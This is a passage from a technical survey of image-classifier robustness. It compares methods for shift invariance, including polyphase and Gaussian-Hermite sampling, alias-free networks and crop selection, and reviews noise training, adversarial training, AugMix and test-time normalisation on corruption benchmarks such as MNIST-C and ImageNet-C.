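| Even places | 4 2 1 0 (energy 21) | 1 0 0 0 (energy 1) |
| Adaptive sampling keeps | 4 2 1 0 | 0 4 2 1 |
| Average with adaptive sampling | 7/4 | 7/4 |
| Average with odd places only | 1/4 | 7/4 |

A circular shift moves the values from one grid to the other but does not change them, so the network selects the same values with or without the shift. A later ReLU cannot break this match, as it can with blurring. Applied to 4 2 1 0 and 0 4 2 1, for example, it gives the same numbers in shifted places. If every subsampling layer uses the method, the filters wrap around the edges, and the network ends in global average pooling, then a circular shift by whole pixels cannot change the network's answer unless grids tie.

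Polyphase sampling makes the network discard the same detail each time but does not prevent aliasing, so designers often add a blur, as Singh and colleagues note. Its guarantee of consistent output also fails for shifts by a fraction of a pixel, because the new samples fall between the old ones and were in none of the original grids. When Michaeli and Soudry put polyphase sampling into the smallest XCiT, the model gave the same answer after every whole-pixel circular shift, but only 87.5% of the time after half-pixel shifts, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary model. Accuracy on unshifted photographs fell from 70.4% to 68.4%.

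### Measuring positions from the strongest response

Singh and colleagues' own method, Gaussian-Hermite sampling, measures positions in a feature map from its largest value instead of from the corner of the image. It has three steps:

1. Find the largest value in the map and use its position as the origin, with coordinates that wrap around at the edges.
2. Describe the map by a set of numbers called moments, each of which measures how strongly the map resembles one smooth standard pattern.
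3. Build a smaller map from these moments.

If f(i, j) is the value at row i and column j, counted from the origin, the moment of order (p, q) is

A(p, q) = C Σᵢ Σⱼ Hₚ(i) H_q(j) f(i, j)

Here C is a constant, and Hₚ is a Hermite polynomial multiplied by a bell curve, which gives a wave that crosses zero p times and fades out on both sides. Higher orders capture finer detail. To make an N×N map, the method uses only the orders below N in each direction, which both smooths and shrinks the map.

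A circular shift moves the largest value along with everything else, so every f(i, j) stays the same, and so do the moments and the small map. The output is invariant rather than equivariant because the strongest response always ends up in the same place, so a flattening layer after it would not break the invariance to circular shifts.

The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over ten training runs, in per cent. Consistency covers all four networks, and the other columns give accuracy.

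| Sampling method | Consistency | ResNet-18 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0–91.9 | 91.96 | 89.76 | 90.05 | 91.40 |
| Blurring | 96.5–98.1 | 94.28 | 91.56 | 94.12 | 92.98 |
| Polyphase | 100 | 94.48 | 91.75 | 94.07 | 92.93 |
| Gaussian-Hermite | 100 | 95.54 | 91.72 | 94.40 | 93.13 |

All three remedies made the networks more accurate as well as more stable. Gaussian-Hermite sampling was clearly more accurate than polyphase sampling only in ResNet-18. In the other networks, the two methods differed by at most 0.33 points, not much more than the variation between training runs. In a separate trial on rotated MNIST digits, a network built to handle rotation scored 98.8% with Gaussian-Hermite sampling, 98.1% with polyphase sampling and 96.7% with ordinary pooling.

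When Singh and colleagues turned the CIFAR-10 photographs upside down, the ResNet-18 with their method was still 100% consistent under shifts, but only 49.7% of its answers were correct.

The two methods with a guarantee, polyphase sampling and Gaussian-Hermite sampling, are slow. In a speed test on small images, they took 2.56 and 2.71 milliseconds respectively, compared with 0.27 for ordinary max pooling and 0.41 for blurring.

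Relying on a single largest value is also risky. If two values tie, the origin is ambiguous, though the researchers never observed a tie. Near-ties could be a bigger problem, because a little noise or a new column of pixels could make the second-largest value the largest. The origin would then jump, and the whole map would move with it. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only shifts that leave all the values unchanged.

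### Alias-free networks

Blurring fails partly because the next ReLU creates new high frequencies. The alias-free CNN, which Hagay Michaeli, Tomer Michaeli and Daniel Soudry introduced in 2023, deals with the ReLU directly. It applies each nonlinear function in four steps:

1. Interpolate the feature map onto a finer grid.
2. Apply the function to every point of that grid.
3. Remove all frequencies that are too high for the original grid.
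4. Return to the original grid.

The finer grid can represent the new frequencies, so the network can remove them before they cause aliasing. This cannot work perfectly for a ReLU, because its sharp corner creates arbitrarily high frequencies, so the designers replaced it with a polynomial. Squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency, since cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ. More generally, a polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d, so a sufficiently fine grid can represent every frequency it creates. With subsampling and normalisation that also avoid aliasing, the network is invariant to circular shifts by any distance, including fractions of a pixel.

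Michaeli and Soudry extended the idea to transformers in 2025 with their Alias-Free ViT, a modified XCiT. XCiT computes three sets of feature maps, K, Q and V, from its input. To decide how strongly to mix feature i with feature j, it multiplies the maps Kᵢ and Qⱼ at every position and adds up the products:

Σₙ Kᵢ(n) Qⱼ(n)

When the image shifts, both maps move together, so the sum does not change, just as in global pooling. The network uses these sums to mix the V maps, which move with the image, so the mixture does too. Standard attention, which compares positions instead of features, does not have this property for shifts smaller than a patch.

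The Alias-Free ViT also shrinks the image gradually, with a low-pass filter before each reduction, and has no position codes. It keeps XCiT's GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, because polynomials lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. The stability is therefore nearly perfect but not guaranteed. These are the ImageNet results for the larger model, XCiT-Small, under circular shifts, in per cent:

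| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Accuracy under the worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 71.3 |
| Polyphase | 81.3 | 100 | 94.0 | 78.2 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.1 |

The alias-free version lost 0.2 points of accuracy on unshifted photographs and gained almost 10 points under the worst shift. However, it took 487 hours to train on eight graphics processors, compared with 98 hours for the polyphase version and 69 for the ordinary one. Michaeli and Soudry attribute most of the extra time to the repeated changes of grid.

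Built-in invariance gave mixed results on small data sets, where it might be expected to help most because the network has less to learn. After training on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-100, the alias-free XCiT-Small was 85.8% accurate and the ordinary one 85.6%. When both trained on CIFAR-100 alone, the alias-free version scored 83.4% and the ordinary one 85.3%. All the runs used the ImageNet training settings, which may not suit the alias-free network on small data sets.

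### Realistic shifts as a test of the guarantees

The proofs for circular shifts assume that the shifted image contains exactly the same pixels as the original. When a 224×224 window moves one pixel sideways across a larger photograph, 224 of its 50,176 pixels are replaced by new ones. This is less than half a per cent of the image, but the proofs no longer apply.

Shifman and Weiss tested how much this matters with an alias-free CNN based on ConvNeXt-T. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs as in their other tests. The table gives the percentage of photographs whose result changed under at least one allowed shift.

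| | Label, one pixel | Retrieval, one pixel | Label, nine pixels | Retrieval, nine pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ConvNeXt-T | 10.2 | 40.8 | 24.8 | 78.8 |
| Alias-free version | 2.7 | 10.2 | 12.3 | 45.0 |

The alias-free network would score 0 throughout under circular shifts, so its guarantee does not carry over to these shifts. It still keeps much of the benefit, failing about a quarter as often as the ordinary network under one-pixel shifts. These are worst-case figures, and a single random one-pixel shift changed the alias-free network's label only 1% of the time. Its accuracy on these photographs was 74.9%, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary network.

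Michaeli and Soudry found a similar benefit for the Alias-Free ViT. Under realistic shifts of up to six pixels, it was more accurate in the worst case than the ordinary and polyphase versions of XCiT-Small and three other transformers. Circular shifts help check a proof and find faults inside a network, but a score of 100% on them is a poor predictor of how a network will perform with a moving camera.

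### Choosing a crop before classification

Shifman and Weiss's own remedy, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, leaves the network as it is and changes only its input:

1. Consider every k×k window of an n×n image.
2. Give each window a score that depends only on the pixels inside it.
3. Select the window with the highest score among those that score higher than all eight of their neighbours.
4. Classify only that window.

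If the same window is selected before and after a shift, the classifier receives the same pixels and must give the same answer. The window does not have to be centred on the object. One of the two scoring rules illustrates this well, because it multiplies the pixels by fixed random weights, sums the products and takes the remainder after division by a constant. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to a spot that differs in brightness from its surroundings.

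The bound comes from counting windows. An image contains (n − k + 1)² of them. If the image can shift by up to Δ pixels in each direction, all its shifted versions together contain (n − k + 1 + 2Δ)² different windows, and (n − k + 1 − 2Δ)² of these appear in every version. If the highest-scoring window is one of these, it wins every time. Assuming that each window is equally likely to have the highest score,

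worst-case shift robustness ≥ ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

Shifman and Weiss used windows of 140×140 pixels in 224×224 images. For one-pixel shifts, the bound is (83/87)², or 91.0%. It holds for any classifier, but it is a probability over images and does not guarantee the result for a particular photograph. The random rule is designed to meet the assumption of equal likelihood. That assumption is harder to justify for the Mexican hat rule, which favours certain kinds of content.

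These are the results with the random rule for one-pixel shifts, in per cent, before and after adding crop selection:

| Model | Accuracy | Label, worst case | Retrieval, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1 → 82.7 | 93.5 → 98.7 | 62.4 → 94.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 → 67.8 | 85.4 → 97.9 | 57.0 → 95.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 → 78.1 | 94.4 → 98.3 | 65.6 → 94.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 → 73.3 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 59.2 → 93.5 |

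All four models exceeded the bound, because a good classifier often gives the same answer when the selected window changes. With either rule, DINOv2 lost about 1.5 points of accuracy and the two ConvNeXts lost between 4.5 and 5.4. The drop of only 1% reported in the paper's abstract does not describe the ConvNeXts. The selected window contains only 39% of the image's area, and DINOv2 evidently handles a tight crop better.

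A larger window would preserve more accuracy but weaken the bound. Shifman and Weiss suggest selecting a 224×224 window, the usual input size, from a 256×256 photograph, and expect no loss of accuracy. But their formula would then give a bound of only 78% for one-pixel shifts.

The bound also weakens quickly as shifts grow, dropping to 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels with 140-pixel windows. The alias-free CNN is a useful comparison because it is also based on ConvNeXt-T. For one-pixel shifts, crop selection with the Mexican hat rule kept the label stable for 97.9% of photographs, compared with 97.3% for the alias-free network. For nine-pixel shifts, the alias-free network did better, with 87.7% compared with 83.0% for crop selection. Crop selection did better on the retrieval test at both distances.

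Crop selection can also guarantee stability under circular shifts by whole pixels. If windows can wrap around the image edges, a shifted image contains the same windows as the original, so the method always selects the same one. With wrapping windows, DINOv2 reached 100% consistency and 83.9% accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set, compared with 84.1% accuracy without crop selection. Unlike the polyphase and alias-free networks, crop selection required no further training.

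### Effects on corrupted images

Blurring before subsampling could also help against noise, which is strongest relative to the image at high frequencies. Rusak and colleagues compared Zhang's ResNet-50 with blurring to the ordinary one on ImageNet-C, and accuracy rose from 39.2% to 41.4%. The network with blurring was also 0.9 points more accurate on clean photographs, so the gap between clean and corrupted images narrowed only from 36.9 to 35.6 points.

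Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a larger improvement for their more selective filters. Their ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 70.0, compared with 73.4 for Zhang's version and 76.7 for the published ResNet-50. But the published network is a misleading baseline, because the team used different training code. In an appendix, they report that their own ResNet-50 without the filters scored 71.2, although it trained for twice as long as the filtered one. On fog, the corruption error was 66 for the published network, 51 for their unfiltered one and 50 for the filtered one, so the filters can explain very little of that improvement.

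In a fairer comparison, between two of their networks with the same training time and data augmentation, the filters lowered the mean corruption error from 67.4 to 65.5. Error fell most on glass blur, from 90 to 84, and changed by at most one point on each of the three kinds of noise. The benefit is small, similar in size to the improvement that Rusak and colleagues measured.

None of these trials used the translate images from MNIST-C, on which Conv1 was only 56.33% accurate. A CNN with a stride of 1 throughout and global average pooling would be a good model to test on them. If it trained only on clean, centred digits, it should recognise the displaced ones almost as well, apart from border effects and any strokes that leave the frame. High accuracy would suggest that strides and position-specific weights cause most of Conv1's errors on displaced digits, while low accuracy would point to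 border effects or missing strokes, which none of the changes to subsampling can repair.

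## Trials of altered training data and test-time adjustment

Researchers can also keep the architecture unchanged and either alter the training images or adjust a trained network to the images it receives in use. Both approaches have improved scores on corruption benchmarks far more than blurring before subsampling did, but the improvement depends heavily on which corruptions the test contains.

### Training Conv1 on the corruptions

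Mu and Gilmer trained Conv1 on clean MNIST until it stopped improving, then continued training it on corrupted digits. For this second stage, they used the tested corruption alone, all 31 candidate corruptions, or the other 30. The table gives accuracy in per cent, ordered by how much training on the other 30 helped.

| Test images | No corrupted training | The other 30 | Change from the other 30 | All 31 | Only the tested one |
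|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 56.33 | 87.39 | +31.06 | 96.88 | 99.07 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 73.98 | +6.81 | 95.72 | 99.11 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 96.57 | +4.89 | 96.38 | 99.29 |
| Zigzag | 91.79 | 96.13 | +4.34 | 97.92 | 99.05 |
| Glass blur | 94.01 | 96.14 | +2.13 | 96.64 | 98.58 |
| Motion blur | 93.67 | 94.71 | +1.04 | 97.56 | 99.28 |
| Dotted line | 98.09 | 98.81 | +0.72 | 98.82 | 99.27 |
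| Rotate | 93.73 | 94.33 | +0.60 | 97.39 | 99.13 |
| Impulse noise | 95.20 | 95.79 | +0.59 | 97.56 | 98.72 |
| Spatter | 97.76 | 97.74 | −0.02 | 98.10 | 99.05 |
| Shot noise | 98.26 | 98.06 | −0.20 | 97.86 | 99.14 |
| Shear | 97.68 | 96.87 | −0.81 | 98.16 | 99.26 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 94.99 | −2.33 | 97.75 | 99.33 |
| Scale | 96.01 | 85.40 | −10.61 | 97.54 | 99.39 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 75.36 | −16.11 | 98.21 | 99.28 |
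| Mean of 15 | 90.68 | 92.15 | +1.47 | 97.50 | 99.13 |
| Published mean, with clean digits | 91.21 | 92.58 | +1.37 | 97.60 | 99.15 |

The results in the last column require a separate network for each corruption, so a user who does not know which corruption to expect cannot use this approach. They do show that the corrupted images still contain enough information to identify nearly every digit, and that a small CNN can learn to classify displaced digits even though its architecture does not guarantee this. A single network trained on all 31 corruptions handles the whole set and loses only 0.16 percentage points of accuracy on clean digits.

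Of the three, only training on the other 30 corruptions tests the model on an unfamiliar one. Mean accuracy rises by about 1.5 points, but only because of the gain on translate. Average accuracy on the other 14 corruptions falls from 93.13% to 92.49%, with drops of 16 points on stripe and almost 11 on scale.

Performance on the translate corruption may have improved because some of the other corruptions also displace strokes. The elastic distortion, for example, applies a random affine transformation, which can include a shift, to each small patch of the image. So the network had probably trained on displaced strokes, though not on whole digits moved to one side.

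Among the other 30 corruptions, the one most like stripe inverts the whole image, but training on it evidently did not help. Mu and Gilmer do not explain the loss. The network may have learned to recognise inverted images by their white background, which is missing when only a band in the middle is inverted. The loss on scale is just as puzzling, since the training still included rotation, shear and zoom blur.

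### Training on random noise

Rusak and colleagues tried a much simpler kind of data augmentation, Gaussian noise. They added a separate random number to each pixel, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and clipped the results to between 0 (black) and 1 (white). They left half of each training batch clean. Starting from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, they got the best results with σ = 0.5, which is very strong noise.

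Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean photographs barely changed (76.1% to 75.9%). Part of the gain was unsurprising, because the 15 test corruptions include Gaussian noise and two similar types, shot noise and impulse noise. On the other 12, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The gains were large for glass blur (27% to 38%) and pixelation (45% to 55%), but accuracy in fog fell from 46% to 44%.

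Rusak and colleagues compare their noise training with an earlier attempt by Ford and colleagues, who in 2019 trained an InceptionV3 network from scratch with noise of varying strength on every image and gained 3.9 points on ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues gained 8.6 points on the same architecture with half the images clean and the noise strength σ fixed at 0.5.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, explain why the clean half matters. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.05 added to every image. The network's error measure was lowest on test images with almost exactly that much noise and rose for both cleaner and noisier ones.

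This happens because an image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space, and when d is large, nearly all noise of a given σ moves the point by about the same distance, σ√d. So the network trains on the surface of a sphere around each image and hardly ever inside it. Leaving half the training images clean raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. On a corrupted 100-class version of ImageNet, adding noise to every training image lowered accuracy from 47.5% to 46.7%, while adding it to half of them raised accuracy to 55.2%.

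Rusak and colleagues then replaced the fixed noise with noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible. They call this adversarial noise training. It works as follows:

1. The second network, the generator, turns random numbers into a noise value for each pixel. Its filters are 1×1, so the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at its neighbours.
2. The researchers scale the noise to a fixed overall strength, so the generator can change only the distribution of the values.
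3. The generator's training increases the classifier's error, and the classifier's training reduces it again. The two steps alternate.
4. In each batch, half the images are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator and 20% have noise from earlier versions, so that the classifier does not forget those.
5. At regular intervals, a new generator starts from scratch, in case the old one has stopped finding more harmful noise.

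Unlike ordinary adversarial training, adversarial noise training does not tailor a change to each image. It made the classifier far more resistant to noise. The typical amount of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error was 39 units for the original network, 75 after training on Gaussian noise and 137 after adversarial noise training. Accuracy on ImageNet-C reached 51.1%. The method helped much less with the 12 corruptions other than noise, where accuracy was 47.7%, only 0.6 points higher than after training on Gaussian noise.

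A version with one layer of 3×3 filters, which can produce small connected specks, raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%. Rusak and colleagues got their best overall result, 52.6%, by combining it with the repainted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet, but accuracy on clean photographs fell to 74.1%.

### Noise-trained networks on MNIST-C

Both kinds of noise training reached the record 92.4% on MNIST-C. Like Conv1's 90.68%, this mean excludes the clean digits, as the accuracies for each corruption in an appendix show. The researchers also tested a normally trained network of the same architecture, which is a better comparison than Conv1. The table gives some of the results in per cent. Its last column shows the network from Madry and colleagues, which has the same architecture and ordinary adversarial training.

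| Test images | Plain | Gaussian noise | Adversarial noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 96 | 99 | 99 | 55 |
| Brightness | 88 | 98 | 98 | 27 |
| Translate | 57 | 56 | 55 | 53 |
| Stripe | 88 | 91 | 89 | 40 |
| Fog | 50 | 91 | 91 | 63 |
| Zigzag | 86 | 96 | 96 | 74 |
| Canny edges | 72 | 78 | 80 | 84 |
| Mean of 15 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 75.6 |

Fog accounts for about half of the gain from training with Gaussian noise. This is surprising, because noise training slightly lowered accuracy in fog on ImageNet-C and greatly lowered it in Yin and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10-C. MNIST's black background may explain the difference. Negative pixel values are cut off at zero, so noise can only brighten black pixels. With σ = 0.5, the average brightness of a black area rises from 0 to about 0.2. A network trained on such images can no longer rely on a black background,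 which should also help it with fog and added brightness.

Training with noise did not help with the translate corruption. Noise changes pixel values but leaves the digit in the centre, so the training still does not penalise weights that work only for centred digits.

The appendix also shows how much plain CNNs differ from one another. Rusak and colleagues tested three, each with the architecture of a published adversarially trained network. The three CNNs classified 98.8% to 99.5% of clean digits correctly, but averaged 74.3%, 86.9% and 89.8% on MNIST-C. On fog they scored 23%, 50% and 79%, compared with 92% for Conv1. The improvement from 86.9% to 92.4% is therefore smaller than the gap between the best and worst of these plain networks, and a new method can look good because the plain network it is compared with did poorly.

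Some forms of noise training fall short of 92.4%. In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) tested seven "smoothed" classifiers using noise with σ = 0.25. Such classifiers label many noisy copies of an image and return the most frequent answer. The version with simple Gaussian training averaged 87.0% on MNIST-C, and the seven averages ranged from 85.7% to 89.4%. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 65% on the translate corruption and from 25% to 62% on fog.

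### The dispute over adversarial training

Noise training reduces a network's average error over random changes to an image. Adversarial training reduces its maximum error over all changes up to a size limit. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training also protects against corruptions, which are usually much larger than that limit.

The table shows results on both sides, as percentage accuracy on corrupted images. Where given, ε is the largest permitted change to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

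| Test images | Source | Adversarial training | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Kireev and colleagues | ε = 1/255 | 74.5 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Kireev and colleagues | ε = 8/255 | 74.5 | 73.8 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Kireev and colleagues | Best ε found | 47.5 | 47.7 |
| ImageNet-C | Rusak and colleagues | Published ResNet-50 | 39.2 | 29.1 |
| ImageNet-C | Rusak and colleagues | Published ResNet-152 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
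| MNIST-C | Rusak and colleagues | Madry and colleagues' network | 86.9 | 75.6 |

Kireev and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the size of ε. Earlier researchers had used published networks trained with an ε chosen for resistance to attacks, not corruptions. A large ε lowers accuracy on clean images, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted ones. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) supports this explanation with results from two architectures trained at a range of ε values. Accuracy on almost all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C declined once ε grew beyond a small value.

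Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) tested adversarial training on four networks in *AugMix*. On average, it raised accuracy on the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C from 71.0% to 72.8% but lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 94.6% to 82.7%.

The results depend on more than the size of ε. Kireev and colleagues also tuned ε on the 100 ImageNet classes, but gained only 0.2 points. They gained 0.9 points when they limited the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel. They chose these values using the test corruptions, which could have exaggerated the benefit, but separate validation corruptions led to the same choices. Even on CIFAR-10-C, where the average gain was large, accuracy fell on fog and low contrast.

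Those two corruptions also reduced accuracy the most in Rusak and colleagues' tests. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 classified 4.6% of foggy photographs correctly, compared with 49.1% for the plain network, and 9.3% of low-contrast photographs, compared with 42.8%. It did slightly better than the plain one on snow and pixelation.

Rusak and colleagues compare MNIST networks that have the same architecture but different training, which Mu and Gilmer's table does not do. All three adversarially trained or similarly protected networks did worse than their plain counterparts, by 2.8 to 11.3 points, confirming that these methods lowered average robustness on MNIST-C.

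At least part of the gap on fog between Conv1 (92%) and Conv2 (65%) comes from differences other than adversarial training. The adversarially trained version of Madry and colleagues' architecture scored 63% on fog, while the plain version scored only 50%.

In adversarial training on MNIST, the perturbation limit ε is usually 0.3, about 76 times the 1/255 that worked best on CIFAR-10. A smaller ε might do less harm or even help, but none of these papers reports MNIST-C scores for a range of values. With a carefully tuned ε, adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10-C but is nearly useless on the larger ImageNet images, where augmentation that takes less compute achieves much more.

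### AugMix

AugMix is a data augmentation method that aims for variety. Hendrycks and colleagues, who included both Mu and Gilmer, wanted to prevent networks from memorising particular corruptions. They used standard operations such as rotation, translation and posterisation, which reduces the number of brightness levels. They left out noise, blur and changes of brightness or contrast, because ImageNet-C tests those. For each training image x, the method does the following:

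1. Make three altered copies, c₁, c₂ and c₃, by applying one to three random operations in a row to each.
2. Draw random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1 and average the copies with them.
3. Draw another random number m between 0 and 1 and blend the result with the original:

m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃)

If m is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original contributes 40% of the final image and the copies 30%, 18% and 12%. A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, but the blending keeps the final image close to the original.

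The method creates two such blends of each image and adds a term to the training error that penalises disagreement. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the network's class probabilities for the original and the two blends, and M their average. The term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = ⅓ (KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M))

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. JS is 0 only if the network gives all three images the same probabilities.

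Hendrycks and colleagues added the parts of their training method one at a time and measured the error rate on CIFAR-10-C. It fell from 26.9% with ordinary training to 17.0% with random operations, 13.1% with blending added, and 11.2% with the penalty for disagreement as well. Most of the benefit therefore came from the variety of the training images.

AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error rate on clean photographs from 23.9% to 22.4%. Rusak and colleagues measured the published AugMix network's accuracy at 48.3% across all 15 corruptions, slightly below that of their noise-trained networks. On the 12 corruptions that are not noise, AugMix did better, with 50.4% against 47.1% for the network trained with Gaussian noise.

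In Kireev and colleagues' comparison on the 100 ImageNet classes, AugMix reached 59.3% accuracy on corrupted images, well above any form of adversarial training alone. Combining AugMix with their own variant of adversarial training, which changes the network's internal feature maps as well as the pixels, raised accuracy to 61.1%.

AugMix also made predictions more stable under shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-P, a set of short videos in which a photograph gradually moves or changes, by counting how often a network's prediction changed from one frame to the next. For moving photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 changed its prediction 43% as often as AlexNet, a ResNet-50 with Zhang's blurring 34% as often, and a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix 25% as often. AugMix includes translated images in training, so the network had already seen this kind of change. A network trained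 with AugMix would have an advantage on the geometric corruptions in MNIST-C for the same reason.

### Similarity between training and test corruptions

Leaving the test corruptions out of the training set does not make the test fair if similar transformations remain. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie give an example in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of AugMix operation, and tested them on motion blur. Translation, rotation and shear reduced the errors considerably, while colour changes did not help. When AugMix overlays several shifted copies of a photograph, the result looks like a blur.

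To measure such similarities, they used the last hidden layer of a trained network. For an alteration t, they calculated the average change that it causes in this layer's features over a sample of images, f(t). The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption c is then the smallest value of

‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

over 100,000 random alterations a produced by the method. They used the smallest distance and not the average because a few similar training images are enough. In one test they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in the training images, and errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images contained it.

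Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic image operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance between the augmented and corrupted images went with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6; brightness was an exception. Because the researchers varied the training themselves, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing networks, although all the combinations came from the same nine operations.

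They then built a new test set to check whether published methods work on unfamiliar corruptions. From 30 new corruptions, such as checkerboard patterns and sparkles, they chose the 10 least similar to those in ImageNet-C and set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. The table shows how many percentage points each method cut from the ordinary network's error rate.

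| Method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (operations chosen by an automatic search) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in random squares) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise training | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (changes to an internal representation of the image) | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

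Every method helped less on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian lost almost all its benefit, while AugMix, which uses a wider range of operations, kept about 60%. Several robust networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, which suggests the new set is not simply harder.

The new averages also depend on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been no better than ordinary training, and AugMix would have been only about 3 points better.

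These results help explain Mu and Gilmer's experiment with 30 training corruptions. When they left out zigzag, the training data still contained straight and dotted lines, and accuracy rose by 4 points. However, nobody has measured the distances between the MNIST-C corruptions. Visual similarity can be misleading, since the result on stripe was poor despite training on inverted images. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the corruptions into dissimilar sets for development and testing. They consider ImageNet-C's extra corruptions too similar to the main ones for this purpose.

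### Shift invariance outside the trained range

The same limit applies to shifts. Engstrom and colleagues had proposed more augmentation as a remedy, and made networks more stable on shrunken photographs in black frames by including such images in the training data. To test what networks learn from this, Azulay and Weiss trained one ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, one on photographs randomly shrunk and placed in a black frame, and one on photographs randomly enlarged and cropped.

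Data augmentation made the networks' answers more stable under one-pixel shifts, but mainly for test images within the range of alterations used in training. Azulay and Weiss found no evidence that the networks had learned to ignore shifts in general.

Augmentation must therefore cover the positions and sizes that will occur in use. This is feasible for a cheque reader, because digits can be only a limited distance off centre. It is much harder for photographs, where objects can appear at any size and in any surroundings.

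### Re-estimating normalisation statistics on test images

Batch normalisation offers a way to adapt a network after training. By replacing the stored means and variances, as described earlier, Schneider and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 11.5 points, slightly more than Rusak and colleagues gained from training on Gaussian noise. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* independently proposed the same method, taking it from domain adaptation, the study of how to transfer a model from one kind of data to another.

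The method needs no labels, but it needs test images. A few images give an unreliable estimate, because the statistics then depend on what the images happen to show. Schneider and colleagues therefore use the stored training statistics as a prior, a starting estimate that the test images gradually override. If μₛ is the stored mean, μₜ the mean over n test images and N the number of images that the prior counts for, the combined mean is

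(N·μₛ + n·μₜ) / (N + n)

and the variance follows the same rule. Suppose the stored mean is 2, haze lowers it to 1, and the prior counts for 16 images. With 8 hazy images the estimate is 1.67, and with 160 it is 1.09. A large N protects against errors from small batches but corrects less of the shift in the statistics.

The content of the batch matters as well as its size. The images must share a corruption, since Schneider and colleagues gained almost nothing when they mixed all the corruptions. Unusual content can also cause a wrong adjustment. If a batch of MNIST digits contained only 1s, which have few bright pixels, the method would correct for the difference as if the lighting had changed. The method therefore suits a camera in steady fog better than a service that receives single photographs from many users.

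Other methods also train the network during use. Mintun and colleagues mention one kind that adjusts the network to make its answers more confident and another that trains it on an additional task requiring no labels.

Mintun and colleagues also combined the two approaches by recalculating a trained network's normalisation statistics on augmented images, without training the network on them. The distance between augmentation and corruption still predicted the errors well. Some of the benefit of augmentation may therefore come from better-suited statistics rather than new features.

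Updating the batch normalisation statistics at test time cannot be expected to fix errors on shifted digits. Batch normalisation averages each feature map over all positions, so moving a digit within the frame hardly changes the mean or variance, apart from effects of the border and the stride. The stored statistics are therefore already nearly correct, and updating them does not change the position-specific weights in the final layer.

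## Surveys of many models and comparisons with people

Surveys test many trained models on the same images, and some also test people to see how recognisable the images still are. Early surveys found that networks did far worse than people on distorted photographs. By 2025 the best models had caught up, but some small classifiers still fail completely under mild noise.

### Accuracy and robustness from AlexNet to ResNeXt

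Hendrycks and Dietterich used ImageNet-C to examine whether years of progress on clean photographs had also made networks more robust. The table gives some of their results.

| Network | Error on clean photographs | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
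| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
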